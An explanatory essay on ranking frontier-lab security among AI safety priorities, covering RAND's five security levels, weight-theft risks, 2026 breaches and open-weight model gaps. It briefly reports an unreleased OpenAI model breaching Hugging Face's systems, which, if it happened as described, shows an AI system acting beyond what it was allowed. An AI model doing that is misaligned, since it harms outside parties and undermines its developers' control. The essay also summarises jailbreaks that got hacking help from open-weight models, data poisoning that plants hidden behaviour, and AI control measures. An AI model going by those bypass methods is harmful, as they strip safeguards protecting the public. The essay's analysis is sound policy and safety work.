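# How High Lab Security Should Rank Among AI Safety Priorities

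## What does it mean to rank lab security as a safety priority?

Lab security is the set of digital, physical, personnel and supply-chain measures that protect frontier labs from theft and tampering. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lab security matters to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, because a stolen model could end up with people who would misuse it or run it less carefully than its developer.

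People who share that worry disagree about how much money, talent and political effort security should get. Some rank it near the top because they think other precautions lose their value once a model leaks. Others rank it lower, either because they expect companies to pay for security anyway or because they fear it will speed up an international race or protect the largest companies from competition.

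### What a lab has to protect

The main asset is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, describes them as massive matrices that labs mostly keep in data centres, though some copies were still on researchers' own machines at the time.

Producing this file costs far more than using it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND notes that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

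A developer whose model weights are stolen still has the original, but nobody can recall the copy. In early 2023 Meta let researchers download the weights of its LLaMA model. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the research group Palisade, told Filan in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* that someone leaked them online within a couple of weeks. Deployment safeguards, such as usage monitoring and account bans, also don't apply to a stolen copy, because they work only while the developer runs the model.

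RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend than a lab's other secrets. Weights take up terabytes, so moving them unnoticed is hard, and most staff can work with a model through an interface that prevents copying. Training methods have neither advantage. An algorithmic secret may be a few lines of code, as Thiergart points out, and an engineer can memorize an architecture. A rival who steals a method still needs chips and data to use it, so the theft is less useful at first, but it can speed up the rival's research for years.

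In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that as AI automates AI research, labs will gain more from running their best models internally than from selling access to them. The most valuable target may therefore be a model that no customer has used. Their draft standard also covers integrity (nobody has altered the lab's systems) and availability (those systems work when needed). An attacker who slips poisoned data into training could plant hidden behaviour in a model without stealing anything. Even a model's answers need some protection, because a competitor can use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

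None of this applies to open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so guarding particular copies is pointless.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They catalogued 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. They used this to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system can stop.

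| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and indiscriminate mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces, two independent layers of defence |
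| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation of stored weights, eight independent layers |

The same intelligence agency can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, depending on how badly it wants the target. SL4 covers operations that top cyber powers can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful they care about most. Thiergart and colleagues compare an SL5 operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

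RAND also words its claim for SL5 more cautiously than those for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with the means then available. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The lists of measures are therefore pooled expert judgement, which is far from settled for SL4 and SL5.

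Researchers have nonetheless adopted the scale. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), for example, presents a method for moving a lab from SL3 towards SL4 by increasing the time a covert theft would take from minutes or hours to days or years. Journalists now use similar ratings. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* put both companies at or just below level three of five.

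### How security became a safety cause

The argument predates the scale. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser, two staff members of the funder Open Philanthropy, published *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, where GCR stands for global catastrophic risk. They expected states to try to steal from leading AI projects, and worried that a malicious or careless thief might be the first to use very advanced AI. They also worried that theft could intensify races between developers, leaving too little time for safety research and testing.

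Zabel and Muehlhauser said this view was already common among people who had studied the question. They added that Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 and had found nobody. The cause was small, as they estimated that work on catastrophic risk had room for about 3 to 15 such specialists at the time. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years.

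By 2022, people working on lab security and AI governance had described the engineering problem in more detail. A model such as GPT-3 depended on dozens of developers, their laptops, cloud services and a vast amount of outside software, any of which could give an attacker a way in. Keeping out ordinary criminals looked difficult but manageable, while keeping out a state attacker (a government's intelligence or military service, or a group working for one) looked extremely difficult. Advocates of more security work treated its feasibility as an untested hypothesis, and they wanted labs to start early because security is hard to add to a finished system.

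RAND's 2024 report then gave companies and governments a common vocabulary. Several labs had already published policies that tied stronger protection to more capable models, but RAND found that these policies lacked concrete security plans. It offered the five levels as a rough blueprint.

A geopolitical version of the argument appeared the same year. It held that China was the most likely thief and that human-level AI might be only a few years away. Its proponents argued that training methods needed protection even sooner than weights, because labs were already developing the techniques behind later models. They also connected security to the lead, meaning how far one developer or country is ahead of the next. They argued that a developer would have time to slow down for safety work if it were a year or two ahead, but not if it were only a month or two ahead.

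### Three tests and the rival claims

Ranking lab security requires comparing it with other safety priorities as well as showing that it matters. *Cause Selection*, by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), sets out three tests that safety funders often use to compare causes. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, including any change in the odds of a global catastrophe. Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to significant progress. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives relative to its size.

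Lab security is hard to score on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Its importance depends on how likely a theft is and how much worse the world would be afterwards, and nobody has observed the theft of a model powerful enough to settle the matter. Its tractability depends on which measures would stop which attackers, and RAND's experts disagree about that. The problem is fairly cheap to solve if SL3 measures would stop everyone, but if nothing would stop a determined state, money spent on the highest levels would at best delay a theft. Neglectedness depends on whose effort counts. Philanthropic spending on lab security could be tiny while the labs themselves employ large security teams to protect their property, in which case a donor who looked only at philanthropic spending would overestimate how neglected the problem is.

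The main alternatives competing for the same resources are alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend; evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave; and governance, which covers laws, standards, international agreements and company policies. A grant can go to security or any of these fields, but people move between fields less easily. Zabel and Muehlhauser described a seller's market in which talented security experts could lead large teams for six- or seven-figure pay, so a small safety organisation had little to offer them. An experienced security engineer may therefore do the most good in security even if the next dollar should go to alignment.

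Advocates can press only so many requests on a government at once, so political effort is limited too. Within a lab, security often competes with speed. RAND warned that SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and those sacrifices would fall partly on the lab's safety researchers.

### Total value and the value of one more dollar

Much of the disagreement about ranking mixes up two questions. One is how much good it would do, in total, to have secure labs. The other is how much good one more person or dollar would do, given what others already spend. A donor or a job-seeker needs an answer to the latter, and a simple formula shows how it relates to the three tests:

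*good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving the whole problem) × (share of the problem solved by each 1% increase in effort) × (percentage by which one dollar increases effort)*

The factors correspond to importance, tractability and neglectedness. A million dollars raises the effort in a $10 million field by 10%, but in a $1 billion field by only 0.1%. Suppose, for illustration, that securing the labs is worth twice as much as solving some rival problem, that a 1% increase in effort solves the same share of each, and that security already receives ten times the money. The next dollar would then do one-fifth as much good in security as in the rival field. So someone could accept that security is the bigger problem and still sensibly give elsewhere.

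The same reasoning applies to careers. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought that a member of a lab's security team could do a lot of good if they were better at the job, or understood AI safety better, than whoever would otherwise hold it. On this view, most of the benefit of a well-staffed security team does not count towards any one recruit's contribution.

Experts who rank projects within AI security also give different answers to the two questions. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists score possible projects separately for importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance, while a free, curated hub of security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness. The two top fives had no project in common. The participants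 compared security projects only with one another, so the results cannot show whether any of them should rank above alignment research. Three of the paper's authors also have a commercial interest in the results, because they work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs, and specifications for such testing came second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses this conflict, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the work.

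The formula assumes that progress comes in small, steady steps, which may not be true of security. RAND stresses that extra spending against one type of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. A lab with excellent software defences can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy on a less secure server. Against a state attacker, the first half of a security budget may therefore achieve little until the second half is spent, and a small donation may be worth much more or much less than the average.

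Someone can rank preparation for strict security highly while opposing strict measures at every lab today. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, recommends that the United States have the tools to raise security quickly, up to SL5, without yet bearing the full cost of using them. Thiergart and colleagues likewise want labs to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first version of their standard focuses on facility construction, hardware procurement and other work that needs years of notice. Money spent on this work early can buy what a much larger sum could not buy in an emergency, but it pays off only if the labs later choose to turn the protections on.

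## How far are frontier labs from stopping a state attacker, and can the gap be closed?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, the level at which a lab can keep out cybercrime syndicates and industrial spies. The article, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), relied on security reviews and two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who once served on the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully met even SL3, and that stopping a state as capable as China would take much more. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the labs were spending less on cybersecurity than their own warnings about risk called for.

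Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable complaint about precision, because outsiders cannot see most of a company's defences or mistakes, and the true level could be higher or lower than the reported one. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account. The dispute over the assessments changes little for state attackers, though, because Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its August risk report.

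### What Anthropic's protections leave out

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent security commentary, summarises the weight-security appendix of the August report, which covers February to July 2026. Anthropic aims its current protections at cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not at sophisticated insiders or states that use new combinations of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker). It says no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

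Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. The name resembles RAND's SL3 but belongs to Anthropic's own scale, which also covers measures against misuse by customers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve any access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which slows theft because the files are so large. Copying two terabytes of weights would take 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second but 23 days at one megabyte per second, giving the security team far longer to notice. The limit depends on monitoring to detect the theft, and it does nothing to stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. Anthropic described its first version as preliminary.

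The insider exclusion is the most disputed part of ASL-3. Anthropic once excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* disputes whether the company meets even this narrower standard. Anthropic still promises to stop corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees. Critics reply that some of the "insiders" it excludes work for other companies and have their own interests. They also point out that many outside attackers can hack an employee's account, so a lab that is vulnerable to insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders.

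Outsiders cannot settle this argument from what Anthropic has published. The August report lists ten security controls and attaches caveats to six of them, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and did not say which six controls they cover. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold a list of weaknesses, which would help attackers, but donors and governments therefore have to take much of a lab's security on trust.

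Anthropic expects state attackers to become harder to stop. Labs keep adding computing capacity from new providers, some with weaker security than others, which gives attackers more places to target. Rivals also have more reason to steal model weights as labs stop them from distilling models from their answers or using false customer accounts to get access.

### Two break-ins in 2026

In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that it took them under 72 hours. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) treated the breach as a sign of how vulnerable frontier labs are.

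CBS News reported a break-in, not a theft of model weights. To steal a model, an attacker has to get in, move through the network to the machines that hold the weights, and then get a very large file out. Labs put their strongest protections around the last two steps. Hacktron's success is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's outer defences were weak, but it doesn't show much about how well the company guarded its models. Still, if three people can get through the outer defences in three days, a state attacker with hundreds of staff can presumably do so whenever it likes, and the security of the weights then depends on the inner defences.

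Anthropic had its own failure that spring. Contractors at outside companies that label data for it exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used models outside their assigned work, and that for about two weeks the key also gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. The contractors did not reach any weights, but Anthropic's own monitoring did not catch them, even though they were far less capable than a state attacker.

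Neither case shows what a state has done or could do. An intelligence agency that stole a model would try to keep the theft secret, so the absence of a known case is only weak evidence that the labs are safe.

### What the labs have promised

In their published policies in 2025, the leading labs mostly planned for SL3 or SL4, even for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Google DeepMind recommended protection from about SL2 to about SL4, with the highest level reserved for systems that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. OpenAI described a "High" security standard without naming the attackers it should stop, and left a stricter "Critical" standard for later. Anthropic went furthest by promising that its next level, ASL-4, would protect model weights from states, although it had yet to specify the measures.

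Anthropic no longer makes that promise on its own. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table below shows the parts on security.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans on its own | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
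| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to devise new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Ambitious security research, and AI analysis of logs from all critical development work | Roughly SL4, with protection against teams backed by top-tier states |

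Anthropic's reason for the split is that if one lab paused to protect itself while others continued, it might lose its influence and leave the least careful developers to set the pace. This problem also largely explains why companies have not paid for more security.

SL4, in the last row of the table, looks too low for the goal Anthropic sets. A model that could automate AI research would very likely be a top priority for any major power, and only SL5 is meant to stop a state's top-priority operations. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic wants labs to defend against the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Members of such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats. On that reasoning, how much security a lab needs depends partly on diplomacy, and much less security might be enough if the United States and China enforced common safety rules.

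For models that automate research, Anthropic's plan relies on finding better defences than it now has. It calls the relevant projects "moonshot R&D", and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that it had chosen two and begun work on them by April 2026. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets against which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI had mixed views of the new approach. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises that nobody would follow in practice, but they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

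OpenAI's commitments are also changing. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, even if OpenAI never means to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached this threshold for hacking. Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

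The episode illustrates a weakness in all such frameworks. A company may reach a threshold before it has had time to build the protections the threshold requires. The 2025 policies of all three labs also allowed them to do less if competitors did less. A lab would struggle to reassure its rivals, because it cannot easily prove its security level to outsiders without revealing how its defences work.

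### What SL5 would take

In May 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a draft SL5 standard, the most detailed attempt so far to describe security measures that go beyond these promises. Besides secure buildings and hardware, its first version covers the skills an organisation needs to run them. Thiergart and colleagues concede that some requirements depart sharply from current practice.

In 2024, RAND identified several of the largest requirements for closing the gap. A lab would need physical limits on the connections between the weights and the outside world, and completely isolated networks on which researchers could train and study models. It would also need hardware that holds a model and lets people use it without letting anyone copy it, much as the sealed devices in banks use secret keys without releasing them.

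Most of this is hard to add later, because a lab cannot easily rebuild the walls, cabling and network of a data centre full of working chips. If secure hardware does not exist yet, somebody has to design, test and manufacture it before a lab can order it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore argue that labs have to start now for SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029.

Some requirements may be beyond any company. A lab can interview its staff and monitor what they do on its systems, but it has no intelligence files to check whether a foreign service has recruited one of them. Thiergart and colleagues identify where private measures may fall short and a government might have to step in. RAND also expected SL5 to require help from the national security community.

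Nevo estimates that full-scale secure facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. No foundation could pay that, so philanthropists can at most fund SL5 designs, standards and prototypes, and companies or governments would have to pay for construction.

Slower research may be the greater drawback. On an isolated network, engineers cannot freely download outside software, work from their own laptops or move results to another system. Each restriction removes a route for attackers but also slows daily work. A lab that accepted these restrictions on its own would fall behind its competitors, which is the main reason to expect that no lab will do so unless a common rule or a government requires it.

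Labs do sometimes accept delays. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI's own models had already caused trouble, and pausing one run is a much smaller sacrifice than permanent isolation. The pause is therefore limited evidence that a lab would accept the daily burden of SL5 to prevent a theft that might never happen.

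The timetable could also be too slow. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its models now score near the maximum on its best tests. If AI takes over most AI research in 2027, a facility that opens in 2029 will protect later models but not the first ones that mattered. Spending more money would help only a little, since a crash programme would probably still need a couple of years.

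### Can a company keep anything from a state?

Some people doubt that any of this would work. Frontier labs employ thousands of people and depend on many more at cloud providers, chip makers and contractors. A state can bribe or threaten any of them, or place its own agent among them. On this view, no organisation can protect something from a determined state if thousands of people can reach it.

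Ladish takes the opposite view, that securing a lab requires no new science. Isolated networks, tamper-resistant hardware and rules that require two people to approve an action all exist already. The remaining work is to fit them together at a company that changes its systems every week, and to get the company to accept the inconvenience. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, has also argued against "security doomers", who regard defence against states as hopeless.

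A simple calculation shows where the two sides part. Suppose that each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance per year of working for a foreign state, and that these chances are independent. If *n* people can each take the weights alone, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is

*1 − 0.999ⁿ*

With 3,000 people, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 95%, and the doubters are right. With 30 people, it falls to about 3%. If theft also requires two of those 30 to cooperate, the attacker needs at least two compromised people, and the chance of that is about 0.04%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the doubters' conclusion depends on thousands of people having access. A lab can reduce that number, though doing so makes the weights harder to work with.

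The calculation also overstates the strength of the defence because it treats the chances as independent, which they are not when a state chooses its targets. Once only 30 people can reach the weights, an intelligence agency knows whom to approach and can spend its whole budget on them. It might instead attack the hardware before it reaches the lab. RAND's experts disagreed about whether even the strictest measures would withstand such an effort, and nobody has yet built an SL5 facility where they could be tested.

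The doubters have a stronger case on training methods than on weights, because engineers need to know the methods to do their jobs. Even plans for defence spread easily inside a company. Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version of its roadmap to avoid informing attackers. But it shares the full version with all its full-time employees, so a state that had recruited any one of them could read it.

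Imperfect defence can also be worth paying for. Labs replace their best models often, so a thief who needs an extra year to get a model out may end up with an outdated one. A harder target also forces a state to use more of its best people and most valuable zero-days, which limits how many labs it can attack at once and raises the chance that someone notices. So SL4 could be a useful goal even if SL5 proves unreachable. The case for SL4 is weaker if a single theft at the wrong moment would be decisive, for example if the stolen model could quickly help build its own successors.

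Closing the remaining gap to SL3 looks like demanding but ordinary security work. SL4 seems achievable for a lab willing to slow down, although no frontier lab has shown that it can operate at that level. The case that labs can reach SL5 rests on expert judgement and a draft standard. Ranking lab security highly because it would stop a state's top-priority operation therefore relies on a capability that nobody has demonstrated. Protecting against criminals and less determined states is a much more tractable problem.

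### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

AI could change these judgements in either direction, but for now its clearest effect is on attackers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations run by people ranging from state services to lone individuals. In most of them, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself, whereas earlier attackers might only have asked a chatbot for advice. Free software now lets anyone automate each stage of a break-in. The report covers only cases that Anthropic detected and chose to publish, so it cannot show what share of all attacks use AI this way.

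Easier access to expertise affects some of RAND's levels more than others. The scale sorts attackers largely by skill and resources. When AI supplies the skill, small groups can attempt operations that used to require a professional team, and a lab that leaves its defences unchanged falls to a lower level. Hacktron's three researchers are one example of how much a small team can now do.

AI adds less to the skill of leading intelligence agencies, because they already employ experts, but it lets them run more operations at once. RAND separates SL4 from SL5 partly by how often a state can carry out an operation. If AI let an agency run its most elaborate kind of attack a hundred times a year, that attack would move from an SL5 threat to an SL4 threat, and SL4 would be harder to reach.

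Defenders also have advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before attackers see it, and they can use AI to read far more activity logs than human staff could. Anthropic plans to do this for all critical AI development. Labs also control who gets their strongest models first. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Anthropic held back Mythos 5 because it was unusually good at hacking, and gave it to invited organisations to help them secure important software. In its view, freely available models such as GLM 5.3 are already about as capable. If so, this head start is short.

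The labs sound worried. Anthropic wrote in its August report that models were improving faster than defences were maturing. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others signed an open letter warning that time to prepare for AI-enabled attacks was running out (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). Several signatories sell security products and so benefit from alarm, although Anthropic gains no obvious commercial benefit from its admission about its own defences.

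Over a longer period, AI could come to favour defenders, because once it has found and removed a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw. AI can already help review code and detect suspicious behaviour, but it will not soon construct buildings or shorten the wait for new hardware. A lab or funder that expects much better AI within a few years therefore has reason to leave some software problems for later and spend now on the buildings, equipment and designs that SL5 would need.

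## Would stolen weights undo other safety work?

The main reason to spend heavily on secure facilities is the multiplier argument, that other safety measures keep their value only if nobody steals the weights. Its advocates apply it mainly to critical models, which are capable enough to help cause a catastrophe. They argue that almost nothing else matters if the leading lab cannot keep these models from people who would run them carelessly.

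If a lab expects its weights to be stolen, making the model safe under the lab's own supervision is not enough, because the model must also stay safe while the thief tries to make it dangerous. Nobody knows how to build a model that does this reliably, so advocates of high lab security would rather prevent the theft.

The argument is strong if a theft would strip away most of a lab's safeguards and give the thief a more capable model than they could soon download for free.

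### Which safeguards would survive

Open-weight models show roughly what a thief could do, because anyone who downloads one controls it completely. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such models for hacking ability. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* listed safeguards that depend on controlling access to the model, including monitoring, account bans and classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers). A thief escapes these safeguards and also escapes AI control, a family of techniques that supervise an untrustworthy model's actions to limit the harm it can do.

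Testing before release offers little protection either. Test results may lead a lab to delay or restrict a dangerous model, but a thief can ignore that decision. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which the AI evaluation group METR published in January 2025, notes that the risk of theft begins once the model exists. A lab can end the risk from customers by withdrawing the model, and the risk from its own staff by stopping internal use, but the risk of theft lasts for as long as the lab stores the weights.

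A stolen model would keep its training to refuse harmful requests, because that training changes the weights themselves. But AISI reports that someone with the weights can often reverse it with little trouble. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers got it to comply by asking again a few times, without retraining it. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policy readers, notes that people also share versions of open-weight models with the refusals already removed.

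A stolen Claude or GPT model might start with stronger refusals than GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But Anthropic was running those Claude models, and a thief would have the weights without the surrounding protections. Fasano and colleagues also work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

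Removing dangerous knowledge works better than teaching a model to withhold it. The explainer describes an experiment from the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, in which researchers filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models, which had 6.9 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), scored close to random guessing on tests of that knowledge but kept their general abilities. Even after being retrained on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the missing material, they scored well below an unfiltered model. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

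The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or found through a search tool. No defence in the experiment withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, and a larger one might infer some of the missing knowledge from related facts. Filtering suits hacking less well than biology, because the knowledge a model needs to write and repair software also enables it to break software.

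A model's goals should survive theft too, unless the thief retrains them. In another experiment that the explainer describes, researchers added documents about well-behaved AI to a model's early training. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%, and some of the improvement lasted through the ordinary training that followed. This suggests that good behaviour might also last if a thief only adapts the model to a new job. It is weaker evidence about a thief who sets out to change the model's goals, since ordinary training isn't designed to undo them.

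Alignment that survives a theft helps more against some harms than others. If the danger is an AI system that pursues its own goals against everyone's wishes, a stolen aligned model is much safer than a stolen misaligned one. The thief also has a reason to leave the alignment in place, because a disobedient model is of little use to anyone. Against deliberate misuse, however, alignment may give no protection. A model that does what its operator wants will do so for a thief, and a lab that wants it to refuse bad operators must rely on refusals or values that a thief can train away.

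So theft removes nearly all the safeguards against misuse but perhaps only some of those against loss of control. The multiplier argument is therefore a serious challenge to work on better usage monitoring, and a much smaller one to work on giving models trustworthy goals.

### A simple model of the multiplier

Suppose a lab's safeguards would be worth *S* if its weights stayed secure. With probability *p* somebody steals the weights, after which only a fraction *f* of that value survives. The expected value of the safeguards is then

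*S × (1 − p(1 − f))*

If *S* = 10 and *f* = 0.2, a theft destroys four-fifths of the safeguards' value. With a 0.6 chance of theft, the safeguards are worth 5.2 on average. Better security that cuts the chance to 0.3 raises this to 7.6, a gain of 2.4. To get the same result without improving security, the lab would have to make its safeguards 46% better. The multiplier argument is appealing because one improvement in security raises the value of monitoring, testing and every other safeguard that a theft would damage.

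The strongest version of the argument, that almost nothing else matters, holds only if theft is nearly certain and destroys nearly all of the safeguards' value. With these invented numbers, the safeguards keep just over half their value despite a 60% chance of theft. If *p* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.05, about a tenth remains.

A lab could instead raise *f* by building safeguards that survive theft. In the example, raising *f* from 0.2 to 0.6 would add 2.4, the same as halving the chance of theft. Filtering dangerous knowledge and shaping a model's goals early in training are attempts to build such safeguards. Both are much cheaper than an isolated data centre, and developers of open-weight models could use them too. However, researchers have mostly tested them on small models, and nobody has shown that they would raise *f* anywhere near 0.6 for a frontier model.

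The value of *f* also depends on which kind of harm a funder cares about. A funder mainly worried about loss of control might set *f* at 0.8, on the view that a well-aligned model mostly stays aligned after it is stolen. Halving the chance of theft then gains only 0.6. If the main worry is misuse, the funder might set *f* at 0.05, and the gain would be 2.85.

So far the model assumes that theft is the only way for careless actors to get such a capable system. Let *c* be the chance that the same actors get equal capability anyway, by training their own model or downloading one. The safeguards fail to cover those actors if either event happens, so their expected value becomes

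*S × (1 − (1 − f)(c + (1 − c)p))*

With *c* = 0.7 and the original values of *S* and *f*, cutting *p* from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the value from 2.96 to 3.68. The gain is 0.72, down from 2.4, because security makes a difference only in the 30% of cases where the actors would not have obtained comparable capabilities without theft.

This formula treats a thief and an independent developer alike, although an independent developer inherits none of the lab's safeguards. Correcting for that lowers both totals but leaves the gain at 0.72. The formula also keeps *c* fixed when security improves, which is a more important simplification. A rival can also use stolen training methods to catch up, so a lab that guards its methods may lower *c* as well as *p*. If the same security programme also lowered *c* from 0.7 to 0.6, the total gain would be 1.28.

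### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best available evidence on *c* is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which several groups measured in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, made a similar comparison for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Their colleagues Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, did the same for hacking ability alone. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with secret ones.

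| Estimate | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months for the best open-weight model, 6 for the best American one |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Various | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones |

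The estimates differ partly because the gap shrinks when a strong open-weight model comes out and then grows until the next one. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model beat every closed model but one on another general index at its launch in October. A funder who set *c* from that week's scores would have thought security nearly worthless, but would have been less sure using scores from a month later.

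The gap between open and closed models shows no clear trend either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025, which grew to four months by May 2026. AISI found that the gap in hacking shrank, after being 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), AISI judged that the hacking gap had broadly held since July. Kimi matched a closed model on three new simulated networks about five months after that model appeared in June.

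Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind could be wrong in either direction. Developers can train on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. This could explain why open-weight models look so much further behind on secret questions. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have underestimated them slightly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. That is a less favorable assessment than a gap of a few months might suggest.

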